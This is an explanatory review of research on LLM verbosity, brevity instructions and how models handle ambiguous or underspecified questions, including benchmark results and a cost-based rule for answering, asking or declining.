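To count verbose replies automatically, Zhang and colleagues used only questions whose correct answers had at most three tokens. They told 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could, and counted every reply of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o exceeded the limit in 50.4% of its replies to questions about whole books and film scripts. The abstract gives this as the model's overall rate, but GPT-4o's average across the five datasets was 29.4%.

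Verbose replies were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in each reply. On questions about research papers, GPT-4o's concise replies contained 70% of those words and its verbose replies 44%. The average gap across all models and datasets was 12 percentage points, even though this measure favours long replies, which have more chances to include the right words.

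Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty in four of the models. For the three open models they used perplexity, which is high when a model assigned low probability to the words it produced. For the closed model they sampled several answers to each question and measured how much the answers differed. Uncertainty rose with length in all four. They suggest this happens because models generate text one token at a time. When uncertainty is low, an informative first word is much more probable than the alternatives, but when uncertainty is high, the probabilities are more evenly spread and the model may start with a safer word, such as one from the question. That word is rarely a complete answer, so the model has to continue.

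The counting rule may exaggerate the link between length and error. Every correct answer in the test fits into three tokens, so a wrong answer that is a long name counts as verbose even if it can't be shortened. Hard questions might also cause both the uncertainty and the extra words, in which case shortening the reply wouldn't make it more accurate. A wordy reply to a request for brevity is still a useful reason to check the answer. Zhang and colleagues sent questions first to the small model Mistral 7B and passed them to GPT-4o only when the reply was verbose. The combined system was verbose 16.2% of the time, less often than GPT-4o alone. The models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

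### Explaining after the user has finished

A short reply can still be excessive if the user no longer wants one. People often end an exchange with "Got it" or "thanks", which calls for a brief acknowledgement or no reply. Moore, An and colleagues (2026), in *NC-Bench*, tested whether models recognise such signals. They took 14 patterns from research on how people converse and wrote short dialogues for each. The tested model wrote the next turn, and a second model classified its type. The second model's pass-or-fail verdicts agreed closely with a human annotator's.

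In one dialogue, the user asks about Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, gets a one-sentence explanation and replies "Got it." A suitable response is "Glad to help clarify!" The unsuitable response explains the idea again in different words, which a test of accuracy would not penalize.

The seven models, six of them small open ones, responded suitably to 75% of such closing remarks. In 81% of the failures they kept explaining, which happened after about one closing remark in five overall. When the user withdrew a request with "never mind", they responded suitably 84% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model, passed 90% to 95% of the closing remarks in each of the test's three sets, while the smallest Llama model passed 45% to 60%. Each model's percentage for a set is based on only 20 dialogues, so one reply changes it by five points.

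A limit on length doesn't prevent a model from explaining something the user has already understood. The sample instructions in NC-Bench told models to keep each turn to about one sentence, but a model can follow this instruction and still give an unnecessary explanation. YapBench includes "thanks" as a prompt, but with no earlier conversation. To test for this fault, testers need whole conversations and have to record what each reply does as well as how long it is.

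### The case for longer answers

Poddar and colleagues compare extra text to a business-class seat, which uses more energy than an economy seat and gets the passenger there no sooner, but may make the journey more enjoyable. Neither Poddar and colleagues nor Borisov and colleagues asked users whether they enjoy longer answers.

Borisov and colleagues cite a 2024 study of search-result explanations for the finding that people prefer simple explanations of simple events and more complex ones only when the subject requires them. They also cite a 2021 study in which chatbots that demanded less mental effort were associated with more favourable user attitudes. Both findings favour short answers to simple questions, but the first also implies that a short answer to a complicated question will disappoint users. Raters in ProactBench mostly preferred replies with a useful addition, but they were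 responding to what the addition did for the user and were not asked to judge length.

An explanation may also teach something that a bare answer can't. Asked how many metres there are in 29 centimetres, Google's Gemma 2 explained that a metre has 100 centimetres and divided 29 by 100. When Poddar and colleagues told it to give only the minimal answer, it replied "0.29". That is enough for a carpenter cutting a board, but a pupil learning to convert lengths needs the method. The pupil would probably learn more from the longer reply, but none of these benchmarks measured what readers learned. A tester could find out by giving people one version or the other, then asking them to do a new conversion without help.

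Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks where detail helps, such as teaching and step-by-step instructions, so that their benchmark doesn't reward brevity for its own sake. Without such tasks, a model that answered everything in one word would rank first.

### Whether instructions to be brief lower accuracy

The obvious way to reduce excess length is to tell the model to be brief. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found conflicting effects on accuracy, mainly because they used very different questions.

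The clearest evidence that requesting concise answers can do harm comes from Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*. They wrote questions based on satirical news articles and put them to 17 models as if they were serious. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. A model failed if it presented the made-up story as fact. Some system prompts were neutral and others included a request for a concise answer, for example one "in a few words". These requests made a statistically significant difference for 11 of the 17 models, with performance falling by up to 20%.

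Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves no room for the explanation a model needs to reject a false claim. Lack of space can't be the whole reason, since "None that I know of" is a safe reply in five words. Perhaps the models treated a request for a few words as a request for the name of a country. Either way, the result concerns questions that invite a false answer, so it doesn't show how much a brevity instruction reduces accuracy on ordinary ones. The study also left out reasoning models, which can work through a problem before they write a short reply. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) announced a later version of the benchmark that includes them.

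Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found a large effect in the opposite direction. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from standard tests and selected the 115 on which small models had beaten large ones. He then gave those problems to four large and three small models with an instruction to be brief, such as a limit of 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40% to 67%, while the small models' accuracy fell by three points. Hakim concludes that large models make errors on easy problems because their answers are too long.

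The 26-point gain is hard to generalise because Hakim measured it on under 8% of the problems, which he selected because large models had done badly on them. Some of those failures probably depended on the exact wording of the prompt, so any rewording would have turned a few into successes. Hakim had no condition that reworded the prompt without asking for brevity, so he can't separate the effect of brevity from the effect of rewording. He calls the narrowing of the gap between large and small models an upper bound, because he chose large models that were especially prone to overlong answers.

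The effect also varied with the task. In mathematics and science, the large models overtook the small ones, but those results are based on 13 and 11 problems, respectively. In reading comprehension, the gap widened slightly, which Hakim attributes to the need to combine information from several sentences. Asking for only the final answer, without reasoning, lowered accuracy in both large and small models.

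Two further studies show how the choice of score can make short answers look better than they are. In Poddar and colleagues' tests, the instruction "Only provide the minimal answer" shortened replies by about 60% on average and "Answer briefly" by about 38%, and the quality score usually went up. That score measures how closely the wording of a reply matches the target answer and penalises extra words, so deleting a true but unneeded sentence raises it without making the answer more correct. The replies still kept nearly as much of the target wording as before, so the instructions mostly removed surplus text.

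*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) measured the faithfulness of answers generated from retrieved documents, meaning the degree to which the documents support an answer's claims. Answers to neutral prompts scored 0.86, those to concise prompts 0.82 and those to verbose prompts 0.64. After a statistical adjustment for length, verbose answers scored higher than concise ones, 0.82 to 0.71. The study attributes the concise answers' original lead over verbose ones to their having fewer claims that could fail. However, an instruction to be brief works by changing the length, so adjusting for length removes much of the effect being tested. The adjusted score is useful for comparing how well systems stick to their documents, but the unadjusted score matters more to a reader who has to rely on the whole answer.

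Anyone who plans to add a brevity instruction should therefore try it on their own questions first. They should ask the model each question three times, once with the usual prompt, once with the brevity instruction, and once with a reworded prompt that doesn't mention length. The third version provides the comparison that Hakim's experiment lacks. The set should include questions with false premises and problems that take several steps, since short replies are most likely to go wrong on these. People should then mark every claim in each reply as right or wrong, and record separately whether the reply answers the question, because otherwise a model could improve its score just by saying less.

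## How to decide whether to answer, ask or decline when a question is ambiguous

The shortest sufficient answer to a question depends on what the question means. When a question has several readings, a tester has to decide whether the model should answer, ask or decline before scoring its response. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models nearly always answer such questions directly. A test that counts every direct answer to an ambiguous question as a mistake will therefore fail almost every model, even on questions where a good guess was the most helpful reply.

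### Doubt about the meaning and doubt about the answer

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes doubt about what a question means (denotational uncertainty) from doubt about the answer once the meaning is clear (epistemic uncertainty).

Suppose a quiz-writer asks a chatbot for the NBA record for points in a game. The chatbot knows the records for a player, a team and both teams together, but can't tell which one the quiz-writer wants. A clarifying question would resolve this. Now suppose the conversation makes clear that the quiz-writer means a single player, but the chatbot is unsure whether the record is 100 or 98. Asking the quiz-writer won't help, because they wouldn't have asked for the figure if they knew it. The chatbot should look the record up, mark its answer as a guess or say that it doesn't know.

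A single confidence figure hides the difference. In the notation of Cole and colleagues, the probability of an answer a to a question q is

P(a | q) = Σ P(d | q) × P(a | d),

where the sum runs over the possible readings d. The first chatbot might give a 50% chance that the quiz-writer means a single player and be certain that the player's record is 100. The second might be certain of the reading and 50% sure of the figure. Both have 50% confidence in "100", yet only the first should ask.

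### An expected-value rule

The choice between answering and asking depends on how likely a misreading is and how much harm it would do. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this. A question has two readings, and the likelier one has probability p. A right answer is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong one costs w points, and replying to a clarifying question costs the user c points. If the model knows the answer under each reading, the expected values are

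answering: p − (1 − p)w
asking: 1 − c.

Asking is therefore better than answering when c, the points lost by asking, is less than (1 − p)(1 + w), where p is the probability that the model has understood the question correctly and w is the number of points lost for a wrong answer. With w = 1 and p = 0.7, answering earns 0.4 points on average, and asking is better when c is below 0.6. With p = 0.95, answering earns 0.9 points on average, and asking is better only when c is below 0.1. But if a wrong answer loses 9 points instead of 1, the limit at p = 0.95 rises to 0.5, so a model that is 95% sure of the user's meaning may still need to ask.

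The quantity (1 − p)(1 + w) is the value of information, meaning how much the user's reply would improve the expected result. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that a model should ask only if the value of information of its best available question is greater than the penalty for asking it. The common practice is instead to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. That threshold is the same for guessing an animal in a parlour game as for guessing a disease, although in their tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a right diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a right animal. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking.

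### Adding lists and declining

A model can also answer the question under both interpretations. If the right answer alone is worth 1 point to the user and the extra answer subtracts l points, giving both is worth 1 − l. Declining is worth 0 because it gives the user nothing.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores conversations in a similar way. The score is the accuracy of the final answer, minus a penalty for each clarifying question and for each word of the assistant's last reply. If listing several answers adds m words, it scores higher than giving a single answer when the gain in accuracy exceeds m times the penalty per word. The penalties depend on the situation. A list is awkward on a small screen or when a voice assistant reads it aloud, while some users at a desk would rather skim a list than answer a question.

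Saparina and Lapata (2025) favour listing answers in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, but they allow for at most five readings and suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more. They also pair each answer with its reading. For example, a request to a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" might apply the budget to both genres or only to thrillers. The two readings need different database queries, and a user who received both queries without labels couldn't tell which one to run.

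So far the model has known every answer. Now let k be the probability that its answer is right once the reading is settled, and assume that an answer to the wrong reading is always wrong for the user. The values become

answering: pk − (1 − pk)w
asking: k − (1 − k)w − c
listing: k − (1 − k)w − l.

The gain from asking shrinks to k(1 − p)(1 + w), because clarifying a question helps little if the model can't answer it. The table uses w = 1 and c = 0.2, with l = 0.15 for short answers and 0.5 for page-long ones.

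| Situation | Answer | Ask | List | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95, short answers, model knows them | **0.90** | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 |
| p = 0.7, short answers, model knows them | 0.40 | 0.80 | **0.85** | 0 |
| p = 0.7, page-long answers, model knows them | 0.40 | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0 |
| p = 0.7, short answers, k = 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.15 | **0** |

Declining is the best choice only in the last row, where the model lacks knowledge. Ambiguity alone justifies declining only if a clarifying question and a list would each be more trouble for the user than the answer is worth. Even then, pointing the user to the league's record book is better than just refusing.

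### When the user can correct a wrong guess

These values assume that the conversation ends with the answer. In a chat, the quiz-writer can reply, "No, I meant a team." If such a correction subtracts r points and does no other harm, answering first is worth 1 − (1 − p)r. With p = 0.7, answering first is better than asking unless a correction subtracts more than three times as many points as replying to a question. This is because the user has to correct the model only when its guess is wrong, but would have to reply to a clarifying question every time.

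The argument fails if the user doesn't notice the mistake. For example, a quiz-writer who wants the team record and gets only "100" may print the wrong record. Stating the assumed reading along with the answer helps prevent this. The argument also fails for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that takes corrections into account. It writes several hypotheses about what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to each possible clarifying question and estimates how much better the next answer would be. It asks only if that improvement, less the user's effort, is worth more than answering at once.

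The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user could correct answers, REVOIR with the small model Llama 3.1 8B needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method tested. With GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections allowed, rules for asking questions simply to reduce uncertainty about the user came close to REVOIR's accuracy, but the model asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. A question can reduce uncertainty without improving the answer. For example, a chatbot that learns whether the quiz is for adults or children knows more about the quiz-writer, but the scoring record stays the same. Real users may be less patient or less clear than simulated ones, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name tests with real users as an important next step.

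### Estimating doubt from repeated answers

To apply the rule, somebody has to estimate how much doubt the model has. Cole and colleagues compared ways of doing this with PaLM, a Google model of the time. They took the model's main answer to each question and then drew ten more answers with some randomness. They compared four measures of confidence:

- Likelihood is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer.
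- Repetition is the share of the ten samples that match the main answer.
- Diversity gives more confidence when the samples contain fewer distinct answers.
- Self-checking shows the model its sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true.

The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer got more confidence than every wrong one.

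| Measure | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.843 | 0.731 |
| Repetition | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| Diversity | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Self-checking | 0.712 | Not tested |

Repetition was more reliable than likelihood on ambiguous questions, but the two were about equal on clear ones. Self-checking did worst on the clear questions, and the researchers didn't test it on the ambiguous ones. If 80% of the model's answers had to be correct, it could answer 26% of the ambiguous questions using repetition and 17% using likelihood. With three samples, repetition scored 0.769 on the ambiguous questions, so most of its advantage over likelihood required more than three samples.

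However, Cole and colleagues accepted an answer that was right under any reading of the question, so a model that always gave the player's record to people who wanted the team's would have scored well. Repetition also couldn't reliably identify ambiguous questions. The best measure correctly classified 58% of questions as clear or ambiguous, compared with 53% for labelling every question "ambiguous".

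A model's sampled answers can disagree because the question has two meanings or because the model is guessing, and counting how many match doesn't show which. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes how a system that treats all uncertainty as a sign of error will predict that the model's answer is wrong when the question has several right answers.

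### Belief-augmented generation

The wording of the samples may reveal what a count can't. If some replies begin "In the FIFA World Cup" and others "In the Rugby World Cup", the disagreement comes from the question. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, use this in a method that they call belief-augmented generation:

1. The model answers the question ten times, and the system keeps the full text of every reply.
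2. A new prompt gives the model the question and its ten replies. It tells the model to answer if they largely agree, ask if they address different readings, and abstain if they contradict one another on the facts.
3. The model chooses one of these and writes its response.
4. If it asked a question, the user replies. The model then produces ten new answers and uses them to decide whether to answer or abstain.

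The method needs no training, but it requires at least ten extra replies and another prompt for each question. The researchers tested three versions of the prompt on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, just over half of them ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated a user whose hidden intention was one reading of the question. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct for that reading. For the middle column, the researchers rewrote the question to remove the ambiguity.

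| Model | Ordinary answer | Question rewritten | Belief-augmented, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 45.3 | 49.6 | 55.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 24.7 | 25.2 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 68.7 | 69.8 |

The average gain over ordinary answers was 18.5 points, but the last column excludes questions on which the model abstained. A model can raise that figure by skipping hard questions, and abstention accounted for most of the Qwen models' gain. Such a gain is useful if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but it doesn't mean that the models answered many more questions correctly. Choosing the best of three prompts after seeing the results also slightly inflates the method's scores.

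The middle column shows why asking often helps so little. Making the question perfectly clear raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy by only 0.6 points, because the model usually couldn't answer correctly under any reading. Gemini could answer more questions correctly and gained 9.6 points. The worked example accounts for this with k.

Belief-augmented generation was good at identifying hard questions. Ordinary answers from Qwen3 14B were right on 69% of the questions the method answered directly, 17% of those where it asked for clarification and 12% of those where it abstained. It was much worse at identifying ambiguous questions, which made up 61% of those where it asked for clarification and 54% of those it answered directly.

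Some of the clarifying questions were about ambiguities that didn't exist. When the samples named different actors for one film role, a model might assume there were several adaptations and ask which one the user meant. Baan and colleagues argue that such a question is still better than a wrong answer, though it may confuse the user. It also implies that the user was unclear when in fact the model was guessing, so a tester should check that the user's question could really have the meanings the model offers.

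Asking for short samples can interfere with the method. It made them up to ten times shorter with little loss of accuracy, but often removed phrases such as "the FIFA World Cup was in", which show how the model interpreted the question.

### Questions that have no answer

A clarifying question can't help if no reading has an answer. "In which year did Wilt Chamberlain score 200 points in a game?" is clear but has a false premise, and the right response is to correct the premise. *CATWAY* (2026), which applies a similar cost rule to robots, models the user's reply as clarifying an ambiguous instruction but only confirming an impossible or unsafe one. In the second case, the robot has asked a question and still can't carry out the instruction.

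A model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether the question has a definite answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on questions with and without definite answers. The probabilities the models gave their answers separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, scoring 0.64 to 0.84 on the same scale as before, but scored only 0.54 to 0.67 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity scored 0.97 to 0.99 on this second task. Vocabulary may explain part of that result, because the unanswerable questions came from different sources and used different words, and a program using only the questions' words scored 0.87.

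Wagner therefore ran a fairer test on 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum, half of which had false premises. Scores based on answer confidence fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, and scores based on internal activity fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound gave a score of at most 0.67.

Instructing a model to challenge false premises can make it dispute sound ones too. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B disputed 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the internal classifier had marked as suspicious, the model disputed 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones.

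Wagner recommends two thresholds, so that a model answers only if the question seems answerable and the answer seems right. With Llama 3.1 8B, this kept 12 of 16 correct answers (75%) while meeting set limits on both kinds of error, compared with 5 (31%) for a threshold on confidence alone. The sample and the models are small, and a question with no answer differs from one with several. The study supports measuring doubt about the question separately from doubt about the answer, but it doesn't provide a detector for ambiguity.

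### Whether people set the right standard

Instead of calculating the drawbacks of each option, a model could copy what people do. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations in which one player told another how to build a structure in a Minecraft-like world. The conversations contained 40 expressions that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end". Only one of them occurred near the subject of a later clarifying question. The builders asked 182 clarifying questions, mostly about missing details of the task, such as "what color blocks?"

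Many of the ambiguities were harmless. When the instructor said "that's perfect", the builder didn't need to know exactly what "that" covered. In other cases the builder guessed, placed some blocks and asked, "like that?" One builder misread "the previous one" and had to redo the work. Guessing still made sense, because the instructor was watching and blocks are easy to move.

The models asked about these expressions more often than people did. For the 16 that concerned objects in the game, people asked no relevant questions and Llama 3.3 70B asked five. But the models' prompt required them to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, and people had no such requirement. The study also didn't measure whether the extra questions would have saved work.

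People are more likely to ask a clarifying question when a full answer would be long or a mistake would be serious. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 people scenarios such as one in which a customer asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" When the customer's taste was uncertain and the bar had only a few drinks, participants tended to list them all. When it had many, they more often asked what the customer wanted. In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. Ratings were about 20 points higher out of 100 when the instruction allowed two actions instead of one, but a third possible action did not raise them further. They rose by another four or five points when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

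Participants chose from options that included a clarifying question, which may have encouraged them to ask. Even so, the two studies are compatible, because people weigh the risk of a mistake against the trouble of preventing it, and the builders' mistakes did little harm. A tester should therefore not require a chatbot to ask as rarely as the builders did. A chatbot often has less common ground with its user, who may not be able to see that it has misunderstood.

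### Setting the right response for a test question

A tester can apply the rule to each question as follows.

1. Write down the plausible readings. Show several people the question with any earlier conversation and ask which reading they would assume. The share who choose the commonest one is an estimate of p.
2. Rewrite each reading as a clear question and put it to the model several times. The share of right answers is an estimate of k. Two models may then have different right responses to the same question, because one knows the answers and the other doesn't.
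3. Set the costs of a wrong answer, a clarifying question and a longer reply for the intended use, preferably by asking its users. Include the cost of a correction if users can make one and would notice the mistake.
4. Calculate the value of each response, then repeat the calculation with each cost halved and doubled. If the best response changes, accept both.
5. Check the content as well as the type of response. A clarifying question should offer real readings that lead to different answers, a list should label its readings, and a direct answer should fit the likeliest one.

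## How often models answer, ask or refuse when a question is ambiguous

A tester can decide when a model should ask a clarifying question by weighing the risk of a misreading against the trouble of asking. Studies have found that models ask between almost none of the time and about a third of the time. Much of that variation seems to come from the researchers' choice of questions, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what they asked.

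### Search queries with several readings

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 Google queries from AmbigQA. AmbigQA's annotators had found one reading for 425 of these questions and several for the other 575, which they had rewritten as 2,460 clear questions, about four each. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has one answer in the United States and another in Britain.

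Su and Cardie first had each model answer the questions, then asked it in a separate prompt to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, then checked whether each reply from the first test contained an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. A reply could contain more than one of these. The table gives percentages, and its last three columns cover only the ambiguous questions.

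| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Answered | Asked | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 99.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 92.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 97.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 98.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 98.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
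| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 92.7 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 96.5 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 96.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 85.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

On average, the models answered 96% of the ambiguous questions. None asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them or refused more than 1.7%. Qwen2.5 7B answered the fewest, but it answered even fewer of the clear questions, so its missing answers probably had little to do with ambiguity.

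The first two columns support a weaker claim than Su and Cardie's conclusion that the models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% in the first column, and six of the ten models called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B applied the label to 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Claude Sonnet had the widest gap, at 55% and 30%. Some of the questions counted as clear may be ambiguous, since annotators can miss a reading. The prompt also defined ambiguity broadly enough to cover any question that might refer to different time periods. Even so, a model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would often have asked needlessly.

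Models rarely asked clarifying questions, and two of the three that asked most did so more often when the question was clear. Claude Haiku asked for clarification on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones, and Qwen2.5 14B also asked more often about clear questions. Claude Sonnet, the third, asked mostly about ambiguous questions, at a rate of 2.3% compared with 0.2% for clear ones.

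The best model answered every rewritten version correctly for only 22% of the ambiguous questions, so listing an answer for each reading would usually have included at least one wrong answer.

When the models correctly called a question ambiguous, their explanations cited shared names more often than people's did, and scope less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope, because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. A tester who writes questions only about shared names will miss the kind of ambiguity that models overlook.

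The models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant documents. When Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, Claude Sonnet's asking rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3% and Claude Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. GPT-4o also labeled fewer of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that a question is answerable, without checking whether it still has several readings. Anyone testing a chatbot that searches the web should therefore keep search switched on.

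The study's main text names Claude versions 3.5 but an appendix names versions 4.5, so it is unclear which were used, though all ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The judge model's labels were also inconsistent. Some of them imply that at least 99.2% of GPT-4.1's replies contained an answer with no question or refusal, but the judge put only 91.7% in the category for such replies. Small differences between models therefore mean little, although an error of that size can't explain why models answered 96% of the questions and hardly ever asked for clarification.

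### Questions with the subject removed

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, used underspecified rather than ambiguous questions. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same, so any difference in results between the two versions comes from the missing information, not the difficulty of the topic.

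The researchers gave both versions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, and told them to answer "accurately and concisely". They then classified each reply as right, wrong or an abstention, meaning that it only asked for clarification or declined to answer.

| Outcome | Full question | Subject missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
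| Abstention | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Two measures summarise such results. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage = right + wrong
selective risk = wrong ÷ (right + wrong).

When the subject was missing from the question, coverage was 66.3% (31.8 + 34.5) and selective risk was 52.0% (34.5 ÷ 66.3). For the full questions, coverage was 98.3% and selective risk was 39.1%.

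A tester needs to measure both selective risk and coverage. A model that answers only 10 questions out of 100 and gets one wrong has a selective risk of just 10%, but it leaves 90 questions unanswered. Low coverage is better when the questions name no chief and give no other clue, because the model should usually ask who the user means.

Although the models abstained on a third of the incomplete questions, the share of wrong answers fell only from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the answers they did give were less accurate. A model answered both versions of a question in 469 cases. Its answer went from right to wrong when the subject was missing in 97 of these cases, and from wrong to right in 20.

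The last column of the next table shows the share of all the incomplete questions that each model answered wrongly, which is its coverage multiplied by its selective risk.

| Model | Abstained, subject missing | Selective risk, full question | Selective risk, subject missing | Wrong answers, subject missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 33.8% |
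| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 32.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 28.2% |

The models abstained at almost the same rate but differed in how accurately they guessed. Removing the subject raised Gemma 3's selective risk (the error rate on questions it answered) by 18 points and Nemotron's by only three.

Nearly half of the answers to incomplete questions were right, which suggests that some of the questions could still be understood. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shortened questions still narrowed the answer down a great deal. Answering those was reasonable, so the ideal abstention rate was below 100%, though the study doesn't establish how far below.

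Across both versions, 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Nearly all of these were plain or mildly qualified statements, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used words like "definitely". Wrong answers contained hedges slightly more often when the subject was missing (27.3% compared with 22.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. About a quarter of all the incomplete questions got a wrong answer without a hedge, since 34.5% were answered wrongly and 72.7% of those answers had no hedge.

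Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated an assumption, such as "If you mean Geronimo, Apache", or mentioned that something was missing. The researchers counted these by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed some.

Fourteen of the 142 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, so even the full versions were unanswerable. Without these questions, selective risk was lower for both versions, but it still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%. The instruction to be concise may also have discouraged the models from asking.

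### When raters count clarifying questions as errors

An earlier version of the same study reported different figures because both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers instead of abstentions. One of these requests began "I'm not sure which team you're referring to".

Measuring agreement between raters, the usual check on scoring, didn't reveal the mistake. The raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both scored for correctness, including all 19 requests for clarification in that sample, which both marked as wrong. Agreement between raters shows that they are following the same rule, whether or not that rule is correct.

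Sadi and colleagues found the problem when they compared the labels with their written rules. With help from an AI model, they reviewed 468 replies that contained clarifying or refusing language and recoded 247 of them as abstentions, including 238 replies to incomplete questions. Before the audit, the only recorded abstentions were four empty replies that had reached the length limit, so the models' asking rate would have appeared to be zero. If the raters had marked all 238 replies as wrong, selective risk on the incomplete questions would have been about 68% instead of 52%.

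Anyone who scores such a test should first write a few sample replies and check which label each one gets. The samples should include one that only asks a question, one that declines, and one that both answers and asks a question. Recording the parts of a reply separately is safer than forcing it into a single category. A rater can note whether the reply contains an answer, a clarifying question, a stated assumption, or a hedge, then mark any answer as right or wrong.

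The corrected figures still count clarifying questions and refusals together, so 33.7% is an upper limit on how often the models asked and on how often they refused. The researchers have released all the replies, which would let someone count the two separately.

### Why the asking rates differ

Su and Cardie's models asked for clarification on at most 5% of ambiguous questions, while Sadi and colleagues' models asked or declined to answer on about a third of incomplete ones. The difference most likely comes from the questions. "What's the most points scored in an NBA game?" looks complete, so a model can easily miss the second reading. "Of which tribe was this chief?" is visibly incomplete because no chief has been mentioned. YapBench's nearly empty prompts, such as "help", are even more obviously incomplete.

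Results for a single model support this explanation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts sampled at random from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, asked a clarifying question in response to 1.6% of these prompts, which were not selected for ambiguity, whereas it had asked or declined on 31.7% of the questions with a missing subject.

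There is little sign in the data that newer models ask more often. Gemma 4 abstained slightly less often than Gemma 3 on the same incomplete questions. But the two studies had no model in common, so differences between models may still account for part of the gap.

The scoring rules differed too. Su and Cardie counted any reply that contained a clarifying question, even if it also gave an answer, while Sadi and colleagues counted only replies that gave no answer. Su and Cardie's broader rule should have raised the rate of clarifying questions they measured, so it can't explain why their rate was so much lower.

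### Where refusals do occur

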